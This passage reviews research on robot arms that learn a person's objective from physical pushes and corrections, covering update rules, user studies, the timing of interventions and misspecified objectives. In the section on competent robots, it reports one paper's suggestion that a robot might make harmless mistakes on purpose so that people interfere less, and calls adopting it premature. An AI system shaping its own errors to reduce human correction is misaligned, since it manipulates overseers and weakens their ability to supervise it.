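The same data are relevant to the assumption that the objective is a weighted sum, which keeps the update rule simple. When the software inferred goals from the corrected motion using a weighted sum, its error was 1.57 (where zero is perfect), compared with 0.07 using a small neural network. The test concerned where an object should go, using features such as progress towards the target, so the result may not apply equally to preferences about the height of a coffee cup. But it suggests that a rule with one number per feature may be too crude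 for some of what people correct.

### How much the simplifications cost

Losey and colleagues measured the loss in a simulation like the one with the laptop, except that the person wants the cup nearer the table. One version of the robot uses the update rule. Another keeps a full belief about the weight but plans as if it will know the true weight at the next moment. The third uses impedance control and does not learn.

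They compared the robots on regret, which is how far the robot's motion falls short of the best possible motion under the person's true objective. When the simulated person chose pushes according to the model that the robot uses to interpret them, the normalised regret was 0.55 with the full belief and 0.62 with the update rule. In the main version of the simulation, the person instead guided the cup back to the preferred path, as in the laptop simulation. The robot with the full belief again did best, because the person had to correct it at one fewer time step. Both learning robots did far better than impedance control, and Losey and colleagues call the difference between the two learning robots negligible by comparison.

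That seems fair for this task, but the task was small. The fuller method had to consider only two values, 0 and 1, for one weight. The researchers also chose the step size so that the simple update rule's estimate after the first push matched that of the full belief, which a designer could not do for a robot in a kitchen. They compared the two only on this toy problem because the fuller method needs too much computation in more dimensions, so it is unknown how much a seven-jointed arm loses by using the simple rule.

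### Ten people and a real arm

The first user study, which appears in both papers, compared the update rule with impedance control on the JACO2, a seven-joint robot arm made by Kinova. The ten participants, from the University of California, Berkeley, all had technical backgrounds, and none had used this robot before.

In each of three tasks, the arm carried a cup from a start to a goal on a 15-second trajectory. It tilted the cup in one task, carried it too high above the table in another, and took it over a laptop in the third. The researchers showed participants the robot's original path and the desired one, then asked them to get the desired behaviour with as little physical intervention as possible. After a practice task in which the arm came too close to them, participants did each task twice with each robot, and the researchers varied which robot came first.

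With the learning robot, participants used less force, spent less time pushing and ended up with a path closer to the desired one. All three differences were significant (p < 0.0001). The effect was weaker on path quality (F = 21.9) than on force (F = 86.3) or time (F = 75.5). F measures the gap between the two robots relative to the scatter in the results.

The participants also rated both robots on a seven-point scale, on which a higher number is better.

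| Rating | Impedance control | Learning | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot understood what I wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 | < 0.0001 |
| Correcting it took little effort | 1.25 | 5.10 | < 0.0001 |
| It worked with me | 1.80 | 4.80 | < 0.0001 |
| I could easily anticipate its response | 4.90 | 4.70 | 0.82 |

Bajcsy and colleagues also expected people to find the learning robot more predictable, but participants did not. Nor was there a significant difference in whether they found the robot's responses surprising (p = 0.37). One participant remarked that a hard enough push would sometimes make the robot "fall into another mode", after which it did things correctly. The robot in the two-path example could give that impression, because the first push changes a number that the person can't see and the second makes the planner switch paths. With a springy arm, a person can tell after one push that it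 will return to its old path, even though that path is wrong.

People also improved slightly on their second attempt at a task with the impedance-controlled robot, but not with the learning robot. Bajcsy and colleagues suggest that impedance control may be easier to get used to.

Bajcsy and colleagues gave participants a path to reproduce instead of having them convey their own preferences, because the researchers could not have measured performance against a preference that existed only in someone's head. But people in a kitchen may be less sure what they want, or may change their minds halfway. The study therefore tests whether the robot can learn a known objective from pushes, and it provides little evidence about whether that objective would be the right one.

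Each task also had only two features, path length and the one that was wrong. A single weight was enough to express the preference, so the robot could not make the tilt mistake from the worked example. The measure of path quality would not have detected that mistake, because it covered only the feature that needed changing. On the table task, a robot that lowered the cup but spilled half its contents would have scored no worse. The researchers had also supplied the right features, so the robot did not have to discover which ones mattered.

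The robot used what it learned only for the rest of the current delivery. Bajcsy and colleagues leave open how and when it should apply a learned objective to a new instance of the task. Their formal model keeps the person's weights constant during a task, but the true weights can change from day to day. Starting tomorrow's delivery with today's weight of 0.6 would therefore be a further assumption, and the study gives no evidence for or against it.

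### Coactive learning: improving the next attempt

In coactive learning, an older method mentioned earlier, the user slightly improves a path the robot has proposed, and the robot uses that correction for its next attempt. *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* (Jain, Wojcik and colleagues, 2013) applied the idea to robot arms at a grocery checkout, and Jain and colleagues later extended it to household chores.

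Their users see the proposed paths in a simulator before the arm moves. They can tap a better path in a ranked list on a touch screen. They can also take hold of the real arm, which goes weightless when they grip its wrist, and move one point on the path. The robot then changes its weights:

$$w \leftarrow w + \phi(\text{improved path}) - \phi(\text{proposed path})$$

The coactive learning update is the rule of Bajcsy and colleagues with a step size of 1. Losey and colleagues say that the two coincide if the intended trajectory is the planned path with one point moved. In coactive learning, however, the user supplies the better path, and the arm uses the new weights in its next proposal. When a person pushes the arm during the task, the software has to infer the better path from the force, and the arm uses the new weights within moments.

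Because the user's path only has to be somewhat better, Jain and colleagues can prove that the robot's proposals improve. The weights $w$ start at zero, and $w^*$ denotes the user's true weights. Each update raises $w^* \cdot w$ by exactly the amount that the correction improved the path, as scored by $w^*$. So after $T$ rounds, $w^* \cdot w$ equals the total improvement.

The robot proposed the path that scored highest under the current $w$, so the improved path scored no higher. Each update therefore adds at most $4C^2$ to the squared length of $w$, where $C$ is the largest possible length of a feature list. After $T$ rounds, the length of $w$ is at most $2C\sqrt{T}$. Since $w^* \cdot w$ can't exceed the product of their lengths, the total improvement is at most $2C\sqrt{T}\,\lVert w^* \rVert$.

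Now suppose that every correction closes at least a fraction $a$ of the gap between the proposed path and the user's ideal. The total of those gaps is then at most $1/a$ times the total improvement, and the average gap per round obeys

$$\text{average regret} \le \frac{2C\,\lVert w^* \rVert}{a\sqrt{T}}$$

Quadrupling the number of rounds halves this limit. A further term covers corrections that fall short of the fraction $a$, and the corrections need to meet it only on average. But the proof requires the improved path to be better by the user's own standards. Users who compare whole paths on a screen can check this, but a person who pushes a moving arm can't, because the software constructs the intended trajectory without showing it to them.

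Jain and colleagues tested coactive learning on 35 household tasks and 16 checkout tasks. Experts had rated 3,400 paths from 1 to 5, and the researchers scored each algorithm from 0 to 1 on how well its top choice matched those ratings. Averaged over 20 rounds of feedback, coactive learning scored 0.89 on checkout tasks and 0.85 on household tasks, while a planner with hand-written preferences scored 0.57 and 0.44. A method that treated every correction as the user's ideal path scored only 0.45 and 0.54, apparently because imperfect corrections accumulated and contradicted each other.

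They also tested whether learned weights help on new tasks, which the study with pushes did not. A robot that had already learned from similar tasks started ahead on tasks it had never seen, though it had the most trouble when both the object and the surroundings were new. A robot without the earlier training eventually caught up as it received more feedback, so carrying weights over mainly gave the robot a better start.

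In a user study, five students each taught Baxter, a two-armed robot, ten checkout tasks, stopping when they were happy with its top choice. Each task took an average of 5.5 minutes, with about three re-rankings and two corrections by hand. Users relied more on correcting by hand as the tasks got harder. Their ratings of paths they had taught differed from their ratings of paths others had taught by an average of 0.6 points out of 5. Jain and colleagues took this as a sign that preferences varied slightly between users.

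Five minutes of teaching is reasonable for a checkout robot that will move thousands of egg cartons. For one cup of coffee on a 15-second trip, a push takes far less effort, but the user can give it only after the cup is too high. The two methods can be combined because both produce weights for the same kind of objective. A robot could learn from a push during today's delivery and show the user tomorrow's path before it sets off.

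## Working out what a push was meant to change

The person who pressed the coffee cup down twice did lower it, but each push also twisted the robot's wrist a little. The robot therefore reduced its penalty on tilting the cup from 0.5 to 0.35, although the person had no complaint about the tilt. Researchers call this unintended learning, meaning a change to a weight that the person did not mean to change. It is hard to prevent by pushing more carefully, because a seven-joint arm rotates as readily as it shifts position, and a hand pressing on the gripper usually causes some of both.

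The robot can't tell from the force alone which of the changes the person meant, and someone who presses down and twists may want both. Song and colleagues trained a network to sort pushes into five requests, which narrows the possibilities, but knowing that the person wants to guide the arm downwards still doesn't explain the twist. To work out what the person meant, the robot also needs an assumption about how people make corrections.

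### Changing one weight at a time

Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, in *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time* (2018), assume that a person means to change only one feature at any moment. The robot finds the feature that the push changed most and updates only the weight on that feature. Losey and colleagues call this one-at-a-time learning, and they call the rule that changes every weight all-at-once learning.

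In the cup example, each push raises closeness to the table by 0.40 and tilt by 0.15. The change in closeness is larger, so the robot updates only the weight on closeness.

| | Weight on closeness | Weight on tilt |
|---|---|---|
| Before any push | 0.20 | −0.50 |
| After two pushes, all at once | 0.60 | −0.35 |
| After two pushes, one at a time | 0.60 | −0.50 |

The cup comes down after the same number of pushes under both rules. With all-at-once learning, a person who later notices the cup tilting has to push again to reduce the tilt, and those pushes may also change its height.

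Picking the largest change works only if the features have comparable scales. If the software measured tilt in degrees and height in metres, a tilt of 5 degrees would count as a larger change than a drop of 0.4 metres. Losey and colleagues therefore normalise the features to be equally sensitive.

The rule comes from imagining a perfect corrector who wants to change only weight $i$. The robot's path is the best one for its current weights, so a small change to weight $i$ would produce a slightly different best path with slightly different feature totals. The perfect corrector would bend the path so that the totals shift in exactly this direction:

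$$J_i = \frac{\partial \Phi(\xi_r)}{\partial \hat\theta_i}$$

Real people manage this only roughly. If $\Delta\Phi$ is the difference in features between the intended and the planned path, the model is

$$P(\Delta\Phi \mid i) \propto e^{|J_i \cdot \Delta\Phi|}$$

and the robot picks the $i$ that makes the observed difference most likely. The formula takes the absolute value because the person may want the weight higher or lower.

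Calculating each $J_i$ would take too long while someone is pushing. Losey and colleagues instead assume that each weight mainly affects its own feature, and the formula then selects the feature that changed most. This shortcut can give a different answer from the full calculation. Suppose the arm can get the cup very low only by bending its wrist, so loosening the penalty on tilt would also lower the cup. With made-up numbers, loosening the tilt penalty shifts closeness by 0.3 and tilt by 1.0, while raising the weight on closeness shifts them by 0.5 and 0.2. For the push in the example, the full calculation gives 0.3 × 0.40 + 1.0 × 0.15 = 0.27 for tilt and 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.23 for closeness, so it selects tilt, while the shortcut selects closeness. The shortcut happens to be right for this person, but it would be wrong for someone who did want a looser wrist.

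The robot makes this choice at every time step, so one long push can change several weights in turn. A person can press the cup down and then straighten it without letting go, and the robot can learn from both movements. But whenever an accidental twist is larger than the drop, the robot updates only the tilt weight and learns nothing about height at that step. With the all-at-once rule, it would still have learned something wrong about tilt, but it would also have learned something right about height.

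### A simulated person with a bad habit

Losey and colleagues first compared the rules in a simulation where the robot, again a point moving in a plane, could consider path length, height above the table and distance from the person. The weight on path length was fixed, and the robot began with weights of 0 on height and distance. The simulated person wanted the coffee lower, so the true weight on height was 0.5. They did not care how close the coffee came to them, so the true weight on distance was 0.

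When the simulated person guided the cup exactly to their preferred path, the two rules gave identical results. The researchers then added noise and a bias to the pushes, so that the person tended to pull the cup towards their own body while lowering it. Over 100 simulations, this person corrected the all-at-once robot during 5.24 time steps on average and the one-at-a-time robot during 3.56, about a third fewer. The all-at-once robot had inferred early on that the person wanted the cup close to them, and the person spent part of the second half of the task undoing this.

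The one-at-a-time rule is designed for mistakes like the bias in this simulation, where each push was mostly downwards and slightly inwards, and the inward part was always unintended. But a person who wanted the cup both lower and closer would have to teach a robot using this rule those two things at different moments.

### Twelve people and both rules

The same researchers then had twelve people try both rules on the seven-joint arm from their first study. Eleven had technical backgrounds, and none had used the robot before. The arm took a cup from the participant and put it on the table. Its objective covered path length, distance from the table and the cup's orientation. In one task, only the weight for distance from the table was wrong, so the arm carried the cup too high. In the other, the arm also held the cup at the wrong angle, and participants had to correct both.

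The researchers showed participants the robot's path and the desired one. They also explained which features the robot could consider, which rule it was using and how the rules differed, but did not advise anyone to correct one thing at a time.

| Measure | Only the height wrong | Height and angle wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match between final and true weights | No significant difference | One-at-a-time better (p < 0.0001) |
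| Error in distance from the table | One-at-a-time worse (p < 0.001) | One-at-a-time better (p < 0.0001) |
| Error in the cup's angle | One-at-a-time better | One-at-a-time better |
| Weight changes in the wrong direction | Fewer with one-at-a-time | Fewer with one-at-a-time |
| Force and time spent pushing | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The second and third rows show errors in the path the robot would plan with its final weights. The advantage on angle was significant over both tasks combined (p < 0.01), and the reduction in wrong-way changes was significant for each of the two weights (p < 0.0001).

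In the simpler task, one-at-a-time learning thus protected the weight that was already right but was worse at correcting the weight participants were trying to fix. Losey and colleagues report this as surprising and leave open which rule is better for simple tasks. The reason may be that, at each time step, the robot ignored the height if a participant's push changed the angle more. The table weight also moved in the wrong direction less often with one-at-a-time learning, so the robot may have learned too little about height rather than learned the wrong thing.

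The choice of rule had no clear overall effect on how well the arm performed the delivery, and people pushed just as hard and for just as long. Most of the benefit was in the robot's final weights. This helps little if the robot discards its weights after each delivery, but a robot that keeps them would start the next delivery with a better objective if several things had been wrong with the original one.

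Participants also rated how far they agreed that they had to undo corrections because the robot had learned the wrong thing, that some of their pushes only repaired the effect of earlier ones, and that they had to re-teach something the robot had known at the start. By these ratings, the one-at-a-time robot needed significantly less undoing (p < 0.01). Participants also judged that it updated the right aspects of the task more often (p = 0.031). The ratings did not differ significantly on whether participants had succeeded in teaching the task, or on how hard it was to undo the robot's mistakes. Because participants knew which rule they were using, some may have expected fewer stray changes from the robot that changed one weight at a time. However, the recorded wrong-way changes, which do not depend on participants' opinions, are consistent with the ratings.

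### Several pushes that belong together

One-at-a-time learning still interprets each moment of a push separately, which can mislead the robot even when the person does everything right. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes a two-armed robot carrying a full bag of groceries towards a wet patch on the table. The person wants the bag on a dry spot to the left, without squeezing or stretching it, but can push only one arm at a time. Pushing the first arm towards the second squeezes the bag, and pushing the second restores its shape. Interpreted alone, the first push suggests that the person doesn't mind squeezing the bag.

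Their method scores the whole sequence of $K$ pushes. Each push bends the path left by the one before, so there is a path $\xi_H^i$ after every push $i$. For a candidate set of weights $\theta$, the score is

$$D(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \beta^{K-i} R(\xi_H^i;\theta) - \gamma \sum_{i=1}^{K} \lVert a_H^i \rVert^2$$

Here $R$ is the path's score under those weights, and $a_H^i$ is the force of push $i$. The constant $\beta$ makes earlier paths count less than later ones, and $\gamma$ sets the penalty for effort. The intermediate paths count because people avoid ruining the task while correcting the robot.

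A high score is not enough to make a set of weights plausible, because some objectives give almost any path a high score. The software therefore compares $D(\theta)$ with $D^*(\theta)$, the highest score that any sequence of $K$ pushes could have reached under the same weights:

$$P(\text{pushes} \mid \theta) \approx e^{D(\theta) - D^*(\theta)}$$

In a made-up example that ignores the discount and the effort penalty, the robot considers a careful owner, who cares about the bag, and a careless one, who cares only where it ends up. Under the careful owner's weights, the path scores −0.5 after the first push and 2 after the second, for a total of 1.5. The best two pushes would have scored 1.6, since even the best first push squeezes the bag a little. Under the careless owner's weights, the paths score 1 and 2, for a total of 3. But a careless owner had no reason to use the second push on the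 bag's shape, and could have scored 4 by using it to shorten the route. The two likelihoods are $e^{-0.1}$, or 0.90, and $e^{-1}$, or 0.37, so the pair of pushes is about 2.5 times as likely under the careful owner's weights.

Finding $D^*$ is slow because the search covers both when to push and how. Li and colleagues run this search before the task for a sample of candidate weights, trying random timings and optimising the forces for each. The software then only has to calculate $D$ while the person is pushing.

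They tested this with nine people and two real robot arms carrying a bag. The robot had to work out which of three sets of weights matched the preference the researchers had assigned. Each person did the task five times, and the sequence method picked the right weights in 82 per cent of the 45 attempts. A method that treated the pushes as independent was right in 31 per cent, about the same as guessing. A third method, which compared only the final path with the original, was right in 53 per cent, but it could not help during the task because it had to wait for the last push.

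Using only the final path works badly here because a person pushing one arm at a time could not produce a path that was right throughout. In a simpler test, 15 people steered simulated robots in a web browser. With one robot, the final path was about as informative as the whole sequence, because people could correct the robot almost perfectly. With two robots, the method that used only the final path was much less accurate.

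So the benefit may be small for one arm carrying one cup. The bag experiment also gave the robot a short list of possible answers that was certain to include the right one. It did not test one-at-a-time learning, which might have avoided the false lesson about squeezing whenever the first push changed the bag's destination more than its shape.

### Extending a push to the rest of the path

A push can also be an unfinished demonstration. Zhang and Dragan (2019) take this view in *Learning from Extrapolated Corrections*. As Wang and colleagues summarise it, the method extrapolates from a local correction to guess the full path the person had in mind, and learns the objective from that path.

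Any method that compares whole paths has to guess how a push at one point should change the rest of the path, and the guess affects what the robot learns. Suppose a person presses the cup down by 10 centimetres halfway through a trip represented as 100 points. If only the pushed point moves, the path is on average a tenth of a centimetre lower. With the shape Losey and colleagues used in their experiments, where the shift shrinks steadily towards both ends, the average drop is 5 centimetres. If the whole path apart from its ends moves down with the hand, the average drop is nearly 10 centimetres. With the same step size, the change in the weight on closeness would differ by a factor of up to a hundred between these guesses.

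Extending a push along the path can teach the robot something the person didn't intend, even when the push itself is accurate. Suppose the cup passes a laptop a quarter of the way along and a vase at the halfway point, both on its right. Someone pushes the cup 20 centimetres to the left as it passes the vase. Under the steadily shrinking shape, the inferred path also passes 10 centimetres further from the laptop, so the all-at-once rule raises the weight on avoiding laptops, though the person may not have been thinking about the laptop. One-at-a-time learning would probably update only the weight on avoiding vases, because the change is larger there, but that would be wrong if the person had both objects in mind.

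### What the moment of the push adds

People also choose when to push. Suppose the cup travels at the same height for 15 seconds and passes over a laptop at the 10-second mark, and the person presses it down one second before that. Someone who dislikes high cups in general would probably have pushed earlier, so the chance of them pushing at that moment might be 5 per cent. For someone who worries only about coffee over the laptop, it might be 50 per cent. The force on the arm is the same in both cases, but the timing multiplies the odds in favour of the laptop explanation by ten.

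Wang and colleagues tested in 2026 whether the timing of real corrections carries information of this sort. Each of 120 participants supervised a robot arm as it tried 64 times to put coloured shapes into matching holes, and could take hold of the arm at any time. Participants believed that the robot was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded, but it was following paths fixed in advance. The researchers analysed only the first correction in each attempt. People tended to step in late, and corrections in the first 70 per cent of the path made up only 6.5 per cent of the data.

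The first step was to predict when a person would intervene. At each moment, a neural network estimated the probability that the person had already stepped in. It used seven measures of the motion, such as how directly the arm was heading for the right hole, how steady its direction was and how far it still had to go. It predicted better than a network given only path efficiency, the measure most earlier work relies on. Removing any one measure made little difference, except that removing the distance to the hole improved the predictions for corrections made before the final stretch. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that people pay more attention to whether the arm moves as they expect than to how far it is from its target.

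The prediction can then be turned round. For every possible target, the software works out how likely a person with that target would have been to intervene at the moment they did:

$$P(g \mid t_c, \xi) \propto P(t_c \mid g, \xi)$$

where $g$ is the target, $t_c$ is the time of the correction and $\xi$ is the robot's planned path. If someone calmly watches the arm travel left for ten seconds, the hole they have in mind is probably not on the right.

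A second estimate uses the push itself. The software predicts where the person will let go of the gripper, based on where they take hold of it and the direction they first move it, and infers the target from that. At the start of a correction, combining the two estimates located the target more accurately than either one alone, but only when corrections from the last tenth of the path were excluded. When those were included, the combination was less accurate than the push estimate alone. By that point people are usually already holding the arm close to the hole, so the position of their hand indicates the target.

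Once a person had let go, timing added nothing, because people released the shape very near the right hole. The benefit is that the robot can begin helping towards the right target before the person has finished moving it. The laptop example suggests that timing might help more with preferences such as cup height, where the end of the path reveals little, but this is still an open question.

### Comparing moments before and after a push

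*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* uses the same data but turns each correction into many small comparisons. These comparisons train a value function, a neural network that scores each moment of the robot's motion. The method could use the 876 corrections that came early enough to have sufficient motion both before and after them.

After the intervention, the software has both the corrected path and the path the robot would have taken otherwise. One version requires the corrected path to have the higher average score. Another divides each path into 30 equally spaced stages and requires the corrected path to score higher at every stage.

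Before the intervention there is only one path, so the comparisons are between different moments on it. If the motion is assumed to get steadily worse until the intervention, each moment should score higher than the next. The researchers also tried comparing every earlier moment with every later one. In another version, the motion improves up to a peak and then gets worse, and the software estimates where the peak was.

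For every comparison, the probability that the person prefers $a$ to $b$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \Theta\!\left(\frac{V(a) - V(b)}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $V$ is the score, $\sigma$ is set to 0.1 and $\Theta$ is the cumulative curve of the normal distribution. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 per cent, and if $a$ is ahead by 0.1 it is 84 per cent. None of the comparisons requires the preferred behaviour to be the person's ideal.

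To infer the target, the software checks, for each of about 2,500 candidate positions, how well the comparisons would hold if that position were the right one. The researchers trained the network with the true targets so that these would score highest, and tested it on corrections not used in training. They also tested how well the scores predicted the time left until the person intervened.

| How the software builds the comparisons | Error in inferring the target | Error in forecasting the correction |
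|---|---|---|
| Corrected path against planned path, as wholes | 0.703 | 1.12 s |
| Corrected path against planned path, stage by stage | 0.073 | 1.18 s |
| Steady decline, neighbouring moments | 0.159 | 0.94 s |
| Steady decline, all pairs of moments | 0.216 | 1.14 s |
| Peak then decline, neighbouring moments | 0.239 | 1.11 s |
| Peak then decline, all pairs of moments | 0.500 | 1.20 s |

The error for the target measures the mismatch between two sets of probabilities and is zero if they agree. Comparing whole paths did worst, probably because averaging hides the places where the two paths differ. Comparing neighbouring moments worked better than comparing all pairs, which suggests that an intervention shows the motion was getting worse just beforehand but reveals much less about how, for example, seconds two and eight compare.

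The researchers then combined the stage-by-stage comparisons with the steady decline, keeping a separate value function for each. The combination did significantly better on both tests than a baseline adapted from MILE, a method that learns a policy from interventions. In forecasting, the steady decline alone did slightly better than the combination, but the difference was not significant.

When the software received the same scores in shuffled order, its forecasts got significantly worse for every method except the one that compared the corrected and planned paths stage by stage, which was one of six. The order of events before a correction therefore matters, in addition to the overall quality of the motion. Most of the results also held for people whose corrections were not in the training data.

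The researchers tested inference on recorded data and did not use the learned scores to control a robot, so they don't know whether doing so would reduce the need for corrections. The steady decline also fits some errors better than others. An arm heading for the wrong hole looks worse the closer it gets, but a cup carried too high at a constant height is equally wrong the whole way. With the cup, the person may simply have taken a few seconds to step in.

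### What letting the robot carry on reveals

The time before a push is evidence partly because the person could have pushed and didn't. Under Losey and colleagues' update rule, the weights don't change while nobody is touching the arm. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, in *Expert Intervention Learning* (2022), learn from the periods when the person lets the robot continue as well as from the interventions. According to Wang and colleagues, the method treats the moment of intervention as the point where the robot's behaviour becomes undesirable, which divides its actions into acceptable and unacceptable ones.

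Everything the robot did undisturbed should score above some threshold, and whatever it was doing when the person stepped in should score below it. These constraints are looser than those from a comparison with a corrected path. If the person lets the cup travel at 50 centimetres for ten seconds, that is evidence against objectives under which 50 centimetres is intolerable. But it doesn't show that 50 is better than 30, because a person who slightly prefers 30 may not bother to intervene.

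How much the robot can conclude from being left alone depends on how often people let real mistakes pass and how serious a mistake must be before they correct it. Most methods assume that this threshold is the same for everyone, or at least fixed for each person or task.

### Competent robots and legible motion

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, tested whether the robot's behaviour shifts that threshold. Sixty people each supervised the shape-sorting arm for 64 attempts. For half of them, the robot would have succeeded in 25 per cent of attempts if left alone, and for the other half in 75 per cent. For each person, the arm moved in one of three styles. Predictable motion takes a short, direct path. Legible motion exaggerates its direction early so that an onlooker can guess the target sooner, and illegible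 motion first heads for a target the robot doesn't intend to reach. Each of the six combinations of success rate and style had ten people.

The researchers expected people to trust a competent robot and correct it later than an incompetent one, but they report that people corrected it sooner. With legible motion, people stepped in after an average of 13.6 seconds if the robot was competent and 14.8 seconds if it was not, when the robots had 16 per cent and 4 per cent of their paths left, respectively. The gap was similar with predictable motion. Their explanation is that people expect a lot of a good robot and react to the first sign of a mistake, but give a poor one the benefit of the doubt until it is clearly about to fail. The researchers treated about 1,950 corrections from 60 people as independent in their statistical tests, so the small p-values overstate how certain the results are.

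Wang and colleagues also counted people's misjudgements in the 2025 study. People failed to correct 11.3 per cent of the incompetent robot's failures but only 2.8 per cent of the competent one's. They needlessly corrected 2.0 per cent of the incompetent robot's successes and 9.8 per cent of the competent one's. These results were also the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

People left 98.0 per cent of the incompetent robot's successes and 11.3 per cent of its failures alone, so the absence of a correction multiplies the odds of success by 98.0 ÷ 11.3, or about 8.7. This robot succeeds a quarter of the time, so its odds of success start at 1 to 3 and rise to about 2.9 to 1 when nobody intervenes. About 26 per cent of its uncorrected attempts would therefore have been failures. The same calculation gives about 1 per cent for the competent robot.

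The paper reports 4.1 per cent for the incompetent robot and 7.1 per cent for the competent one, which is far from either result. If the labels "low" and "high" competence are swapped throughout these figures, the calculation gives 3.7 and 8.5 per cent, close enough that averaging over participants could explain the difference. This does not prove that the labels were mixed up, but the rates and the design cannot both be right as published. If the labels are the wrong way round, people missed more failures by the competent robot and needlessly corrected the incompetent one, as the researchers had predicted. The timing results also came out opposite to the prediction, and they need confirming too, because they cannot be checked against the published averages in the same way.

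The paper's advice to designers depends on the answer. It recommends that software treat the lack of a correction as a weaker sign of approval when the robot is highly competent, and give less weight to the motion before a correction when the robot is not. It also suggests that a good robot might make occasional harmless mistakes on purpose so that people interfere less. Building any of this into a robot would be premature before someone has checked the labels.

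In both groups, more than nine in ten of the attempts that people left alone were successes, so in this task the absence of a correction was good evidence that the robot was doing the right thing. But each attempt had an obvious right answer, which was to put the shape in the hole of the same colour, and participants had nothing to do but watch. People also missed more failures in the first half of the session than in the second, so a robot should give less weight to a lack of corrections early on. Legible motion made no significant difference to how accurately people judged whether the robot needed correcting.

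The study also tested the idea behind the effort penalty in the push model, that people give up some precision to save effort. Corrections that took more physical effort tended to end closer to the right position and angle, but the correlation was weak. For the incompetent robot, the correlation was significantly weaker with legible motion than with predictable motion (p = 0.0075). A robot should therefore be cautious about concluding that a hard push is precise.

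## Holding back when no known objective explains the correction

A clumsy push can cause unintended learning even when the robot has a feature for everything the person cares about, and a good push can cause it when a feature is missing. Suppose the robot carrying the mug scores paths only on directness, whose weight is fixed, and closeness to the table. It has no feature for tilt. The mug is leaning, so the person presses sideways on the gripper to turn it upright, and the arm sinks a little under their hand. From this push, the software works out an intended trajectory that is 0.12 closer to the table than the planned one. With the step size of 0.5 from the earlier example, the weight on closeness rises by 0.06.

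A long push repeats this change at every time step. After six updates, the weight has risen from 0.2 to 0.56, above the 0.5 threshold where the planner switches to the low path. The robot now carries the mug close to the table, but the mug is still tilted. If the person lifts the arm back up, the weight falls again and the mug stays tilted. Changing only one weight per push doesn't help here, because closeness is the only weight the robot could change.

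A robot's hypothesis space is the set of objectives it can consider. The space is misspecified if it doesn't include the person's real objective. That is the case here, because no weight on closeness describes someone who wants the mug upright. A designer can add a feature for tilt, but Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) argue in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* that nobody can list in advance every feature that users of a real robot might care about.

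### Uncertainty among wrong answers

A robot that keeps a probability for each possible weight can still commit itself too early, because Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with each other. Suppose the two candidate weights from before, 0.2 and 1, have probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent. Neither predicts a sideways push well, but the push lowers the arm slightly, so its chance is 1 per cent under the lower weight and 2 per cent under the higher one. The higher weight's probability rises to 33 per cent after one push and 89 per cent after five. The robot is now fairly sure of something false, and rescaling the probabilities to add up to 100 per cent has hidden how badly both candidates predicted every push.

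Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, propose that the robot should also estimate how well any of its candidates accounts for the push. Their starting point is the usual model of a person who mostly picks good pushes, with the reliability of the choice written as a separate number $\beta$:

$$P(u_h \mid \theta, \beta) \propto e^{\beta\,(\theta\cdot\Phi(\xi_h) - \lambda \lVert u_h \rVert^2)}$$

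(The paper uses costs where this formula uses rewards, so its signs are reversed.) When $\beta$ is 0, every push is equally likely whatever the person wants, and when $\beta$ is very large, they almost always choose the best push for their objective. Most methods fix $\beta$ in advance. If the robot infers it instead, a low value for every candidate weight suggests that the hypothesis space doesn't contain what the person wants.

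Suppose the robot in the example starts by giving equal odds to a reliable person and one who pushes at random, and that a random pusher would produce this sideways push 10 per cent of the time. After one push, the robot puts 89 per cent on the random pusher, and the higher weight's probability rises from 20 to 21 per cent, where it previously rose to 33. Random pushes don't depend on the weights, so the more likely the robot thinks it is that the person pushes at random, the less it learns about the weights from the push.

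### Estimating confidence from wasted effort

The full calculation keeps a probability for every combination of weights and $\beta$. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) does this for complete demonstrations, using 19 sets of weights, nine values of $\beta$ and 1,500 sampled paths to approximate the denominator. This works offline but is too slow to run while someone is pushing the arm.

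For pushes, they assume that the person first decides how the features should change and then looks for an easy push that achieves it. Once the features are settled, the weights cancel out of the formula and only the effort matters. The software can then work out $u_h^*$, the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. The most likely value of $\beta$, again using Laplace's method, is

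$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u_h \rVert^2 - \lVert u_h^* \rVert^2\right)}$$

where $k$ is the number of components in the push, one per joint for a robot arm. If the person wanted the arm lower, they would presumably have pushed down. A push that lowers the arm only as a side effect of a lot of sideways force gets a low $\hat\beta$, which suggests that the person was after something else.

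The raw value of $\hat\beta$ needs calibrating. The researchers told people what to correct and recorded their pushes, so they knew whether a given set of features could explain each one. From these data they fitted two distributions of $\hat\beta$ for each feature, one for pushes the feature explains and one for pushes it doesn't. With even starting odds, Bayes' rule turns a new $\hat\beta$ into $p$, the probability that the push is well explained.

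The online algorithm runs as follows.

1. Plan a path with the initial weights and follow it with the impedance controller.
2. When the person pushes, bend the planned path to get the intended trajectory, and calculate its features.
3. Find the smallest push that would have produced the same features.
4. Calculate $\hat\beta$ from the difference in effort, and $p$ from the calibration curves.
5. Update the weights, scaled by the confidence.
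6. Plan a new path and return to step 2 at the next push, until the arm reaches the goal.

The update in step 5 is the familiar rule with one extra factor:

$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\,\frac{\Gamma_1}{\Gamma_1+\Gamma_0}\,\Delta\Phi$$

Here $\Delta\Phi$ is again the difference in features. For a single feature,

$$\Gamma_1 = p\,e^{\theta'\Delta\Phi}, \qquad \Gamma_0 = (1-p)\sqrt{\nu/\pi}\;e^{-\nu\,\Delta\Phi^2}$$

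$\Gamma_1$ covers the case where the change in the feature is meaningful, and $\Gamma_0$ covers the case where it is noise around the planned path, with $\nu$ setting how small that noise usually is. The new weight $\theta'$ appears on both sides, so the software solves for it numerically. The fraction is 1 when $p$ is 1, which gives the ordinary rule, and the weights do not change when $p$ is 0.

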